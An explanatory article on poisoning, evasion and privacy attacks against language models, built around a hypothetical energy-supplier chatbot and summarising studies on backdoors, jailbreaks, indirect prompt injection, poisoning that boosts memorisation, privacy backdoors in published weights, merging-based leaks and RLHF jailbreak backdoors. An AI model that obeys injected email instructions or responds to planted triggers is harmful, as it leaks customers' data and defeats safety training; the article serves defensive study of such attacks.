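# Poisoning, Evasion and Privacy Attacks on Language Models: How They Interact and Whether One Defence Can Cover Several

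## The three kinds of attack and the question of a shared defence

A language model learns to write by predicting text from a very large number of examples, and this dependence on examples exposes it to several kinds of attack. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Researchers sort most of the attacks into three kinds. Poisoning means tampering with training data to alter what a model learns, or tampering with the weights of a model that others will build on. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Evasion means crafting an input that makes a finished model misbehave. Privacy attacks extract secrets from a model, especially details of its training data.

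Researchers have mostly studied poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks separately, but anyone who runs a model has to deal with all three. The cost of protecting the model and how safe it ends up both depend on whether one defence can cover more than one kind of attack.

Suppose an energy supplier wants a chatbot to answer its customers. It downloads a general-purpose model from an open platform and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. In this case, the texts are several years of customer emails and the staff's replies. The company puts the chatbot on its website and also connects it to the support inbox, where the model reads new messages, looks up account details and drafts answers.

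### What an attacker can touch, and what the company can lose

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes four kinds of access to a model that generates text: control of some training data, control of the weights, the ability to send queries, and control of resources, such as documents or web pages, that the model reads while it works. At the energy supplier, a stranger with a browser and an email address has three of these. Every customer who writes in contributes training data, any visitor to the website can send queries, and anyone who emails the support inbox controls text that the chatbot will read. The publisher of the downloaded model had the fourth, control of the weights.

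Fine-tuning opens further routes for attack. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people share online and merge into a model, and to commercial fine-tuning services, where an attacker can upload data without seeing the weights. A contractor hired by the company to do the training can tamper with both the emails and the weights.

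Security engineers describe an attack's damage by the property it destroys. Integrity means the model behaves as intended, availability means it stays usable, and confidentiality means it does not reveal secrets. Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality "privacy" and list enabling misuse as a separate harm. Misuse counts here as a loss of integrity, because a model that helps with it is not behaving as its developer intended.

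The kinds of attack do not match the properties one to one. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on data and models, list data poisoning only under integrity in their table. Vassilev and colleagues also list it under availability and privacy. The wider list is better, since Wang and Luan report elsewhere in the survey that poisoned data can make a model leak more about its training set.

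### Poisoning through the inbox

Suppose the attacker writes to the company before it assembles its training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three aims of poisoning. It surveys more than 100 papers on the subject, mostly in computer vision. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse for everyone; enough junk correspondence might leave the chatbot too unreliable to use. Targeted poisoning spoils the output for particular inputs, such as questions about one tariff. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

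A backdoor works because a model learns any pattern in its training data that helps it predict. The attacker supplies examples that always pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants, and the model learns the association. It behaves normally on all other inputs, so the company's own tests show nothing wrong. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case, in which an automated customer service system answers certain questions with a fraudulent link.

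How much an outsider can do depends on the details of the training set. Customers write only their own messages, while staff write the replies that the model learns to imitate. Researchers call attacks under this kind of restriction "clean-label", because the attacker cannot choose the answer attached to a poisoned example. Neither a dishonest contractor nor the publisher of the original model faces this restriction. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

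Fine-tuning can also do harm without any attacker. In their own experiments on language models, Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training. The energy supplier could end up with a less safe chatbot after training it only on honest emails. This makes deliberate poisoning harder to recognise from its effects.

### From altered images to jailbreaks and prompt injection

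Evasion began with simple classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Vassilev and colleagues date early demonstrations to 2004, when researchers built inputs that fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The attacker makes a small change to the input in the most damaging direction, and may repeat the step many times. If the input is an image, a person sees no obvious difference, but the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Other researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs.

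Text cannot be changed gradually, the way a pixel can be made one per cent brighter, because a word is either there or not. Swapping a word may also change the meaning. Attacks on today's language models mostly take two other forms.

A jailbreak is an evasion attack that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why handmade jailbreaks work. Models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than general training, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse anything like it. Attackers can also search automatically for text that makes a compliant answer more probable. Some of this text also works on models other than the one used in the search.

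In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions that the user types. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. An email to the energy supplier could contain an instruction to forward other customers' messages to an outside address. If the chatbot complies, the company loses confidential data even though nobody has touched the training set. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an email containing an instruction to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which spreads the attack like a computer worm.

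Researchers can measure how far an attacker has changed an image, and for some image classifiers they can provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. There is no comparably natural way to measure the distance between two emails, and a jailbreak need not resemble any innocent message. A result about small changes to images is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks until someone has tested it on a language model.

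### What the model remembers

Privacy attacks on training data depend on memorisation, in which a model stores details of particular training records as well as general patterns. When the energy supplier trains its chatbot to explain bills, the chatbot can also memorise that a named customer at a known address fell behind on payments after an illness.

Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error on the records it sees, so in the simplest version the attacker measures the error on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. In more elaborate versions, the attacker trains comparison models with and without certain records and checks which group the target model resembles. Revealing membership can be harmful in itself. If the company had fine-tuned only on emails from customers in arrears, showing that someone's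 email was in the set would reveal that the person was in debt. Wang and colleagues likewise note that membership in a medical model's training data can disclose a health condition.

Extraction is a more serious attack that recovers the content of training records, and it can use membership inference as one step. Researchers prompted GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with many different opening fragments, collected the continuations, and then used membership inference to pick out the text that came from the training set. The continuations included email addresses and phone numbers. Vassilev and colleagues add that extraction succeeds more often when the attacker already knows part of the record, such as the first lines of a customer's letter, and that larger models are more likely to reproduce training text exactly.

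The chatbot can reveal a customer's details by reproducing an old email memorised in its weights, or because someone induced it to pass on a message it is reading in the inbox. A training method that prevents memorisation does not prevent the second kind of leak.

### Adversarial training and differential privacy

Two training methods recur in the debate about shared defences. The first is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks generated against it. The developer repeatedly constructs inputs that fool the current version of the model, pairs each with the right response, and adds them to the training data. For the chatbot, these would be jailbreaks paired with refusals, or emails with injected instructions paired with replies that ignore them. Stronger attacks during training produce a more resistant model. The method takes a lot of computing time and usually reduces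 accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat.

Differential privacy (DP) guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. The privacy budget, ε, sets how much the probability may change, and a smaller budget is stricter. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the model in any one step and then adds random noise. DP directly limits membership inference, because an attacker can learn little about whether a particular email was in the training data. It protects only training records, so it does not cover the messages that the chatbot reads in use or the model itself, which a competitor might copy by training an imitation on its answers to many queries (model extraction).

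### Three questions that need separate answers

Three questions need separate answers: whether one attack helps another, whether a defence against one risk changes exposure to another, and whether one defence can cover several risks. If poisoned emails make the chatbot leak more, cleaning the training data removes the extra leakage, but the model still memorises legitimate emails. Conversely, a filter on the chatbot's replies might block both fraudulent links and account numbers, even though the attacks behind them are unrelated.

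Wang and Luan collect cases of attacks strengthening or weakening each other. Poisoning can make membership inference easier, and harmful fine-tuning can leave a language model more open to jailbreaks. Their example of one attack weakening another is less convincing. In it, a defender shapes a model's answers so that any copy trained on them picks up a backdoor. The thief still gets a working copy, though the defender can sabotage it. Cinà and colleagues report a clearer case of interference from the older literature, in which evasion tends to succeed less often when a backdoor works reliably, and vice versa.

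Defences can have side effects even when nobody combines attacks. Wang and Luan cite evidence that adversarial training may make model extraction more effective. Researchers have now begun to measure such effects directly on language models. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applies pairs of defences in sequence to Gemma and Qwen models and measures the earlier defence before and after the later one is added.

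Coverage of several risks is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires testing the same defended model against each attack. Wang and Luan's table of defences lists "defensive training" as partially effective against five attacks, including poisoning, evasion and membership inference, which makes its coverage easy to overestimate. The label names a family of methods, so the entry does not mean that any single trained model resists all five. Li and colleagues did test defences across attack types, but only within fine-tuning security. They found that defences built for one phase (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely worked against attacks from another.

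### Where the question came from

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues described designing generic defences against multiple attacks as an open challenge. Even among the more than 70 poisoning defences they reviewed, only about a sixth had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. They concluded that there was "little knowledge on how poisoning interacts with other attacks". A few studies had tested one defence against both poisoning and privacy attacks, or against both backdoors and evasion.

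Four years later Wang and Luan still found that researchers largely study the threats in isolation and test most defences against a single attack. They propose a stricter standard in which evaluators launch several attacks together or in sequence, report the worst result along with the loss of usefulness, and include at least one adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues also want developers to evaluate accuracy, robustness and other properties together, but acknowledge that such testing takes more resources and can fail to show which of two defences is better.

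Researchers hold four views on a shared defence. Some would limit how much any single record or input can influence the model, which would reduce the effect of a poisoned email and a private one alike, since each is a single record. Others would train the model against worst-case disturbances to its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, in the hope that many different attacks cause similar disturbances there. A third group expects that hardening a model against one risk will often expose it to another, partly by changing what it memorises. A fourth group combines separate defences in and around the model, each aimed at a different route of attack, instead of seeking a single one.

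## How poisoning makes a model leak private data

An attacker who combines poisoning with a privacy attack can expose other people's records that neither attack would expose alone. The attacker doesn't need to see or alter those records beforehand.

### Turning an ordinary record into an outlier

Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a particular customer's email was in the energy supplier's training set. The attacker needs a model whose behaviour changes a lot when that one record is present. Planting many copies of the email makes the task harder, because the model would then memorise the text whether or not the customer's own copy was there. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) bases its attacks on this difference between memorising a text and being influenced by a single record.

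Outliers influence a model the most. A model trained on thousands of similar emails can predict another one well without having seen it, so adding that email to the training data changes the model little. A record that contradicts otherwise similar records changes it much more. The attacker cannot edit the customer's email, but can make it an outlier by planting examples that contradict it.

Tramèr and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They added copies of a target picture with a wrong label to the training data. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned classifier was more than 99.9% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on the picture, so an attacker could not tell which was the case. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, confidence in the right label never exceeded 2.4% if the genuine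 picture was absent, but reached as much as 28.5% if it was present. An attacker who saw a value above 2.4% could therefore tell that the classifier had trained on the genuine picture.

Adding eight mislabelled copies of each of 250 pictures to the training data raised the share of members that the attacker identified from 7% to 59%, with one non-member in a thousand wrongly identified as a member. All the copies of a picture had to carry the same wrong label. When each carried a different one, the attack did worse than with no poisoning, because the classifier's predictions were spread over many labels and training on the genuine picture hardly changed them.

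Poisoning increased detection most for the pictures that had been hardest to detect. Among the hardest 5%, the detection rate rose from 0.1% to 43%, while pictures that were already outliers became only slightly easier to detect. People with unremarkable records therefore cannot rely on being hard to detect, because that depends on the rest of the training set, and an attacker may have written part of it. Differential privacy is an obvious defence to consider, since its guarantee holds even for a poisoned dataset.

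An attacker who supplies enough of the training data can expose other records without targeting a particular one. Tramèr and colleagues also simulated two parties, such as two hospitals, that train an image classifier together, with one mislabelling its entire half of the data. Without poisoning, an attacker who identified half of the other party's records also wrongly flagged 24% of records that were not in the training data. Poisoning cut this to 3%. Cryptographic methods that let the parties train together without showing each other their data do not prevent this leak, because it comes through the finished model.

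### Six-digit secrets in a small language model

Ordinary text has no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which contains about 3 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of Wikipedia text. They added canaries, made-up secrets that researchers plant to measure leakage. Each canary was a 125-token prefix followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the prefix and ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to each.

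Exposure measures how near the top of this ranking the true secret comes:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Exposure is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. It ranges from zero, when the true number ranks last, to about 19.9 bits, when it ranks first and the attacker has the whole secret. One decimal digit corresponds to about 3.3 bits.

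The simple ranking gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits, because any language model assigns a higher probability to a number like 123456 than to a random one. The researchers corrected for this by training comparison models without the canaries and subtracting their average scores. This raised exposure to 7.4 bits before any poisoning.

The attacker then poisoned the training set by planting the known prefix many times, each time followed by a string of zeros. The model became confident in the wrong continuation, so the real number had more influence when it appeared. With 64 insertions, or 0.3% of the data, exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. In a stronger version, the attacker also chose the prefix, using text that the model predicted poorly. Exposure then reached 11.4 bits, and the median number of guesses needed fell from 9,018 to 230. The attacker found 42% of the secrets within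 100 guesses, compared with 10% without poisoning.

Few attackers can choose the words that come before someone else's secret. An attacker could do so by controlling the template of a form that people fill in. Emailing the victim just before they write down the secret could also work, if the company joins each person's correspondence into one long text for training. The rise to 9.2 bits did not depend on choosing those words. Poisoning also helped when the attacker knew only part of the prefix, as long as they knew more than its last eight tokens, or about six English words.

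Poisoning could also replace the comparison models. Without them, poisoning raised exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, almost as much as the comparison models had done. This would matter more for large models, where training even one comparison model may be too expensive. But the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the risk to a current chatbot, because the models were small even for 2022 and the attacker needed the model's probabilities for a million candidate numbers.

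### Teaching a model what to memorise

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs much less knowledge than the one in *Truth Serum*, where the attacker had to build the poison around one known passage. The attacker plants a few dozen innocent-looking sentences that end in invented sensitive numbers. The model learns from these to memorise numbers in that kind of context. When a real person's number turns up later, the model memorises it after seeing it once or twice. The same poison can therefore work against people the attacker has never heard of.

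The researchers tested the attack on Pythia, a family of open language models, mostly using a version with 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's correspondence, plus a 12-digit secret that appeared twice. They repeated each experiment with at least 100 newly trained models and counted a success only when the model produced every digit, which never happened without poisoning.

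With fifty planted sentences on unrelated topics, the attacker extracted the secret about 10% of the time. Success rose to about 40% when the attacker guessed that the secret would follow a short personal biography and planted biographies of Alexander Hamilton. When the planted text exactly matched the victim's prefix, 25 insertions were enough to extract the secret about two thirds of the time. The highest rates in the paper reach 80%, although its abstract reports 50%.

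Removing duplicate records, a common way to reduce memorisation, did not stop the attack, because the attacker can make every planted sentence different. Larger models were more vulnerable across the three sizes tested, up to 6.9 billion parameters. The attacker could also plant the sentences long before the model trained on the victim's data. When the researchers planted 50 sentences a third of the way through pre-training and then trained on 10,000 batches of clean text, they could still extract about 30% of secrets introduced afterwards. The rate was just under 10% when they planted the sentences at the end of pre-training.

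The high success rates depend on timing. The model has to train on the planted text before the secret, and in most of the experiments the researchers queried it immediately after it had trained on the secret. The attack could still extract the secret after several hundred further training steps, but its success rate fell to zero after 1,000. A company that shuffles its records and trains for a long time would therefore expose mainly the secrets that came near the end of training.

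### Weights prepared for a later victim

A company that screens its own emails may still fine-tune a model that someone else has prepared. Two 2024 papers with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* describe an attacker who alters a pre-trained model and uploads it for others to fine-tune. These backdoors need no trigger, because fine-tuning itself activates them.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, used altered weights to strengthen membership inference. Their attacker first trains the model to memorise a list of records that the victim might hold. When the victim fine-tunes the model, its error falls further on the records in the victim's data and rises on the others. The attacker then measures the error on each record to infer which ones the victim used.

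The main test on language models used GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and a set of records containing personal details. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker identified 87% of the members, compared with 5% when the victim started from a clean model. The fine-tuned model's error on ordinary text was the same in both cases, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the tampering. The attacker also identified 66% of the members among similar records it had not targeted.

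Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, took nearly the opposite approach. They used unlearning, which normally removes knowledge from a model, to prepare it to leak data. Developers often train on slightly altered copies of each record to stop a model from memorising the exact wording. Rashid and colleagues reversed this by raising the model's error on altered copies of the target records, which made later fine-tuning fit the genuine records more tightly. They stopped the unlearning before the error on ordinary text passed a set limit, to keep the model usable.

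In the extraction tests, the attacker knew the first fifth of each text and tried to recover the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, poisoning raised the number of texts recovered, out of 500, from 93 to 177 for news summaries and from 8 to 32 for records with personal details. It also made membership inference more accurate on both kinds of text. The poisoning was sometimes noticeable, however, because in the membership tests on personal data it raised Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.15 to about 11. On news, perplexity barely changed.

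Rashid and colleagues also reimplemented Wen and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 and found it no better than an ordinary membership attack on a clean model. They attribute this to the advance memorisation, which lowers the error on non-members as well as members. Differences in set-up could explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used much smaller models and put each personal record into the fine-tuning data ten times, and Rashid and colleagues found that repeating records greatly increases extraction. The 87% figure therefore does not show the typical rate for records that appear once.

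In both studies, the size of the leak depended heavily on how the victim fine-tuned the model. LoRA is a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, LoRA reduced the identification rate from 87% to 33%, and a compressed version called 4-bit QLoRA reduced it to 5%. With LoRA, Rashid and colleagues recovered six of 500 news summaries from a clean model and 18 from a poisoned one, so poisoning still roughly tripled the leak. Both numbers are far below the 93 they recovered from a clean model after full fine-tuning.

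### Storing training examples in the weights

The attacks described so far make a model more likely to leak its training data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, instead designed weights that copy individual examples into the model as it trains, a mechanism they call a data trap.

A data trap uses the arithmetic of a single artificial neuron to recover its input. The neuron multiplies the input by a set of weights, adds a number called the bias, and fires if the total is above zero. When it fires during training, the bias update is proportional to an error signal, and the weight update is proportional to the same error signal multiplied by the input. Dividing the weight update by the bias update cancels the error signal and leaves the input. The attacker sets the neuron so that only a few training examples make it fire.

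Thousands of later updates would normally overwrite the captured example. Feng and Tramèr prevented this by connecting the neuron to the model's output so that the first update usually pushes the neuron below zero permanently, which protects the example from later updates. This fails if the model classifies the captured example correctly. With 50 categories, the theoretical chance of that is about 2%.

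Researchers built traps into BERT, an older language model that companies mostly use for sorting text, and fine-tuned it to classify questions by type. Afterwards, the weights contained whole questions from the training set, nearly word for word, with a few stray words at the end. The method also worked on an image classifier. Both tests used full fine-tuning for classification, and neither involved a model that writes text. The traps reduced accuracy somewhat, and a trap that failed to close could ruin the model, which a victim would notice.

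Reading the stored text required access to the fine-tuned weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could reconstruct training images only from a small, simple network. A related design allowed perfect membership inference through queries. When they tested it on image models trained with DP-SGD, the leakage came close to the maximum that the privacy guarantee permits. When the starting weights come from someone developers do not trust, it is therefore unsafe for them to assume that real attacks fall far short of this limit, as they often do when choosing a loose privacy budget.

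### Merging in a model that knows how to ask

An attacker can also increase leakage without making the victim's model memorise more. Developers sometimes merge models fine-tuned from the same base to combine their skills without further training. They calculate how each model's weights differ from the base, scale these differences and add them together. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, showed that merging can also transfer a tendency to reveal private data.

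The attacker trains a model on text that resembles private data, then teaches it to respond to a special instruction by filling in a missing personal detail or stating whether a passage was in its training data. The attacker then trains the model further on mathematics, medicine or programming, which makes it look like a useful specialist model. After the victim merges it with a model trained on real private data, the attacker sends the same instruction to the combined model.

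The researchers tested four language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Leakage of personal details rose by 3.9% on average, and leakage of membership by 17.4%. Some individual increases look much larger. On the Enron emails, the special instruction recovered 27.4% of personal details from a merged Llama model, compared with 3.3% before merging. A fairer baseline is the 17.4% recovered by giving the unmerged model the text before the missing detail, because an attacker would not have used an instruction that this model had never learned.

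After merging, the simpler method recovered only 10.9%. Merging seems to have weakened the model's memorisation while giving the attacker a better way to extract what remained. A company that tested its merged model only with the simpler method would conclude that merging had improved privacy.

### When poisoning makes the membership test wrong

Membership inference also has legitimate uses. An author may want to show that a company trained a model on their novel, or a customer may want to check that an energy supplier left an email it had promised to delete out of its training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (*What Really is a Member?*, 2025) showed that an outsider can poison the training data so that such a test gives the wrong answer.

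Whether a conclusion about membership is wrong depends on how membership is defined. If a training set contains a close paraphrase of a sentence, it is unclear whether the sentence itself is "in" the data. Some researchers therefore count a text as a member if the training set contains something close enough to it, such as a text that shares seven consecutive tokens with it. Mangaokar and colleagues tried the shared-token definition and three others, based on exact match, similarity of meaning, and the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other.

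The attack exploits the difference between how membership is defined and what the test detects. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a close match and changes words until it no longer counts as a match, while keeping a similar effect on the model. To make a member look like a non-member, the attacker starts with an unrelated text, changes it until it just counts as a match, and replaces the real match with it.

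The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on text poisoned in both ways. They scored each test by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the seven-token definition and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best test's score fell from 0.647 to 0.089, meaning it usually ranked non-members above members. A method that pools evidence from many records also failed, confidently classifying members as non-members and non-members as members.

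Mangaokar and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any test can do. They define a test's advantage as its true-positive rate plus its true-negative rate minus one, added up over all possible thresholds. Guessing has an advantage of zero. Their theorem can be written as:

advantage on clean data + advantage under poisoning ≤ δ*

Here δ* measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero, and a test with an advantage of 0.3 on clean data has an advantage of −0.3 or lower under poisoning. The more sharply a test responds to the training data, the more an attacker can distort its results by changing that data. The limit matters only if the attacker can find good imitations. In the experiments this was often possible, and the test that did best on clean data usually did worst or nearly worst after poisoning.

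Falsely identifying a text as a member is a more serious error than missing a real one. To hide a member under the seven-token definition, the attacker replaces the real match with a text that shares seven tokens with the target and little else. A result of "not a member" is then wrong by the definition, but the model may have learned almost nothing from the target. A false positive, however, can lead to a false accusation. Mangaokar and colleagues describe an author who plants text outside the agreed definition and then uses the positive test as grounds for a lawsuit.

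A membership score is therefore weak evidence in a privacy audit when someone with an interest in the result could have written part of the training data. An auditor who can inspect the training records should do so and treat the score as a supplement. *Truth Serum* also suggests that audits that measure leakage with typical planted secrets can underestimate the risk, because an attacker may turn a typical record into an outlier. A good audit would therefore also measure leakage from a deliberately poisoned copy of the model.

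### What each attacker must know and control

The attacks make very different demands, and the most damaging are not the easiest to carry out.

| Attack | What the attacker tampers with | What the attacker must know beforehand | What the attacker needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, on text | Training text | The words just before the secret | The model's probabilities for every candidate secret |
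| Panda and colleagues | Training text, before the secret appears | At most the general kind of document | Generated text, soon after training on the secret |
| Wen and colleagues | Published weights | Candidate records in full, and some similar data | The model's probabilities |
| Rashid and colleagues | Published weights | Candidate records, or the opening of each | The model's error for membership; generated text for extraction |
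| Feng and Tramèr, on text | Published weights | Roughly what the training data looks like | The fine-tuned weights |
| Guo and colleagues | A model that the victim merges | The text around the missing detail | Generated text |
| Mangaokar and colleagues | Training text | The target record and the definition of membership | Nothing, since someone else runs the test |

The energy supplier's chatbot returns only text, which blocks attacks that need exact probabilities, including the one by Wen and colleagues. It does not stop the extraction attacks by Panda and colleagues, Rashid and colleagues, or Guo and colleagues. Returning slightly more information would weaken this protection. When Wen and colleagues let the attacker see only the five most probable next tokens, the attack still identified 45% of members.

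The stranger writing to the support inbox is the attacker most like the one Panda and colleagues describe. But if the company trains the chatbot to predict only the staff's replies, the model gets no practice at predicting numbers in customers' emails, whether planted or genuine. The attack would then probably work only if staff repeated those numbers in their replies. The publisher of the downloaded model faces fewer obstacles, because the company can read through emails to check for tampering but cannot inspect the model's weights in the same way.

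None of these experiments used a language model with more than 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to the much larger models now in use. Panda and colleagues found that bigger models leak more, but Li and colleagues found that attacks that plant backdoors by editing weights lose much of their effect on newer open models. Li and colleagues did not test the privacy attacks described here, but their result suggests that tampering with weights may not work equally well on every generation of models.

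## How jailbreaks, backdoors, leaks and denial of service lead to one another

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data or weights may still be able to extract memorised text with prompts alone. In one older method, the attacker asks a model to repeat a single word forever. The model sometimes stops repeating the word and produces other text, a small part of which comes word for word from its training data.

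### Confusing a model into reciting its training data

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that precedes memorised text. They gave 500 repetition prompts to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Just before it recited training data, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply and stayed high. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

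H = −Σ p(u) log p(u)

Here p(u) is the probability the model gives to u as the next token, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when it gives every token the same probability. Memorised text seemed to appear only after a long spike in entropy, though not every long spike led to it.

The researchers then searched for short strings of tokens that kept entropy high, and used these as prompts. They counted a response as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a public collection of training text. These prompts produced memorised text in 22.2% of Llama 2's responses, compared with 10.8% for strings of random tokens and 0.2% for the repetition prompts. The search requires the model's weights, so a visitor to the energy supplier's website could not run it, but they could type random tokens, which produced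 memorised text almost half as often.

### How safety training hides memorised text

Those rates come from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot with further training, which also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. On the chat version of Llama 2, the high-entropy prompts extracted memorised text in only 1.2% of responses. An auditor who tested only this version might conclude that the later training had removed nearly all the memorised text.

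Ko and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat version on questions paired with answers to other questions, which weakened its chat training. The rate rose to 3.0%, from 6 responses in 500 to 15. The additional text can hardly have come from the mismatched pairs, so the chat model must still have stored it. Chat training teaches a model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and a model can learn this without losing what it has memorised. But the rise is small, and it does not show how much of the remaining text the chat training erased and how much it only made harder to reach.

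The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, a newer model of the same size, gave a higher rate after the same treatment. It reproduced training text exactly in 6.0% of responses. The rate was 18.8% when up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ.

Commercial chatbots provide more striking evidence. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that tries randomly altered versions of the request until one works.

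The jailbreak succeeded on Claude after 258 attempts, and Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and reproduced only 4.0%, because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini reproduced 76.8% and Grok 70.3% without any jailbreak. These percentages count only long passages that match the book almost word for word. They cannot be used to rank the models by risk, because the settings differed for each model.

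In Claude's case, a refusal was almost the only thing preventing the user from extracting nearly the whole text. But this was an extreme example. The experiment covered eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open Llama model was known to have memorised heavily, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A famous novel also appears on the internet many times, in full and in quotations, while a customer's email may appear in a training set only once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusals can hide memorised text, but weak evidence that a stranger could recover a particular private record.

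### Secrets in the prompt and secrets in the weights

Jailbreaks work much better on private data in a model's current input. In *PIG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed invented personal details, such as bank account numbers, in a model's instructions and then tried to extract them. They developed their attack on open models and reused the successful prompts on two commercial ones. On average, these prompts extracted the details in 87.1% of cases from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 58.6% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, while a direct request succeeded less than 9% of the time.

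These averages combine results with and without an instruction telling the model to protect private information. Adding the instruction reduced the attack's success from 97.1% to 77.1% on GPT-4o and from 85.7% to 31.4% on Claude. Such an instruction is therefore a partial defence, and its effect varies widely between models.

The same researchers also tested whether a jailbreak could extract memorised data, by asking four open models for email addresses from the Enron archive. The jailbreak eliminated almost all refusals, but without examples in the prompt, none of the models gave a correct address. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing, but it cannot make the model produce a fact that it never learned or cannot recall.

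With five examples in the prompt, the attack found the correct address in 41% to 62.5% of cases, and an ordinary request found it in 9.5% to 47%. These figures may overstate memorisation, because many Enron addresses follow the same pattern of first name and surname. A model could work out an address from the examples without having memorised it.

### Backdoors that work as stored jailbreaks

Finding a jailbreak takes effort, and a developer may block it once it becomes known. An attacker who can poison the training data can instead plant one as a backdoor. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed how this could happen during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of safety training.

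In the first main phase of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained to predict which answer they would prefer. In the second, the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest annotator carries out the attack by adding a trigger word to harmful requests and marking the more harmful answer as better.

The researchers tested this on versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of pairs in which it preferred the safer answer fell from 75% to 44%. Corrupting the chatbot itself required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons in this dataset. The attacker cannot choose the answers that the chatbot generates in the second phase, so much of the poison's effect does not reach the chatbot. Poisoning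 3% was enough only if the second phase ran for twice as long or the attacker concentrated on a single harmful topic.

Once the backdoor was in place, the trigger also worked on kinds of harmful requests that the poisoned data had not covered. The same poison did not generalise this way when the researchers trained the chatbot only to imitate example answers. RLHF is useful because it extends safe behaviour from limited examples to new situations, and here it extended the backdoor in the same way. Without the trigger, the chatbot remained as safe as before.

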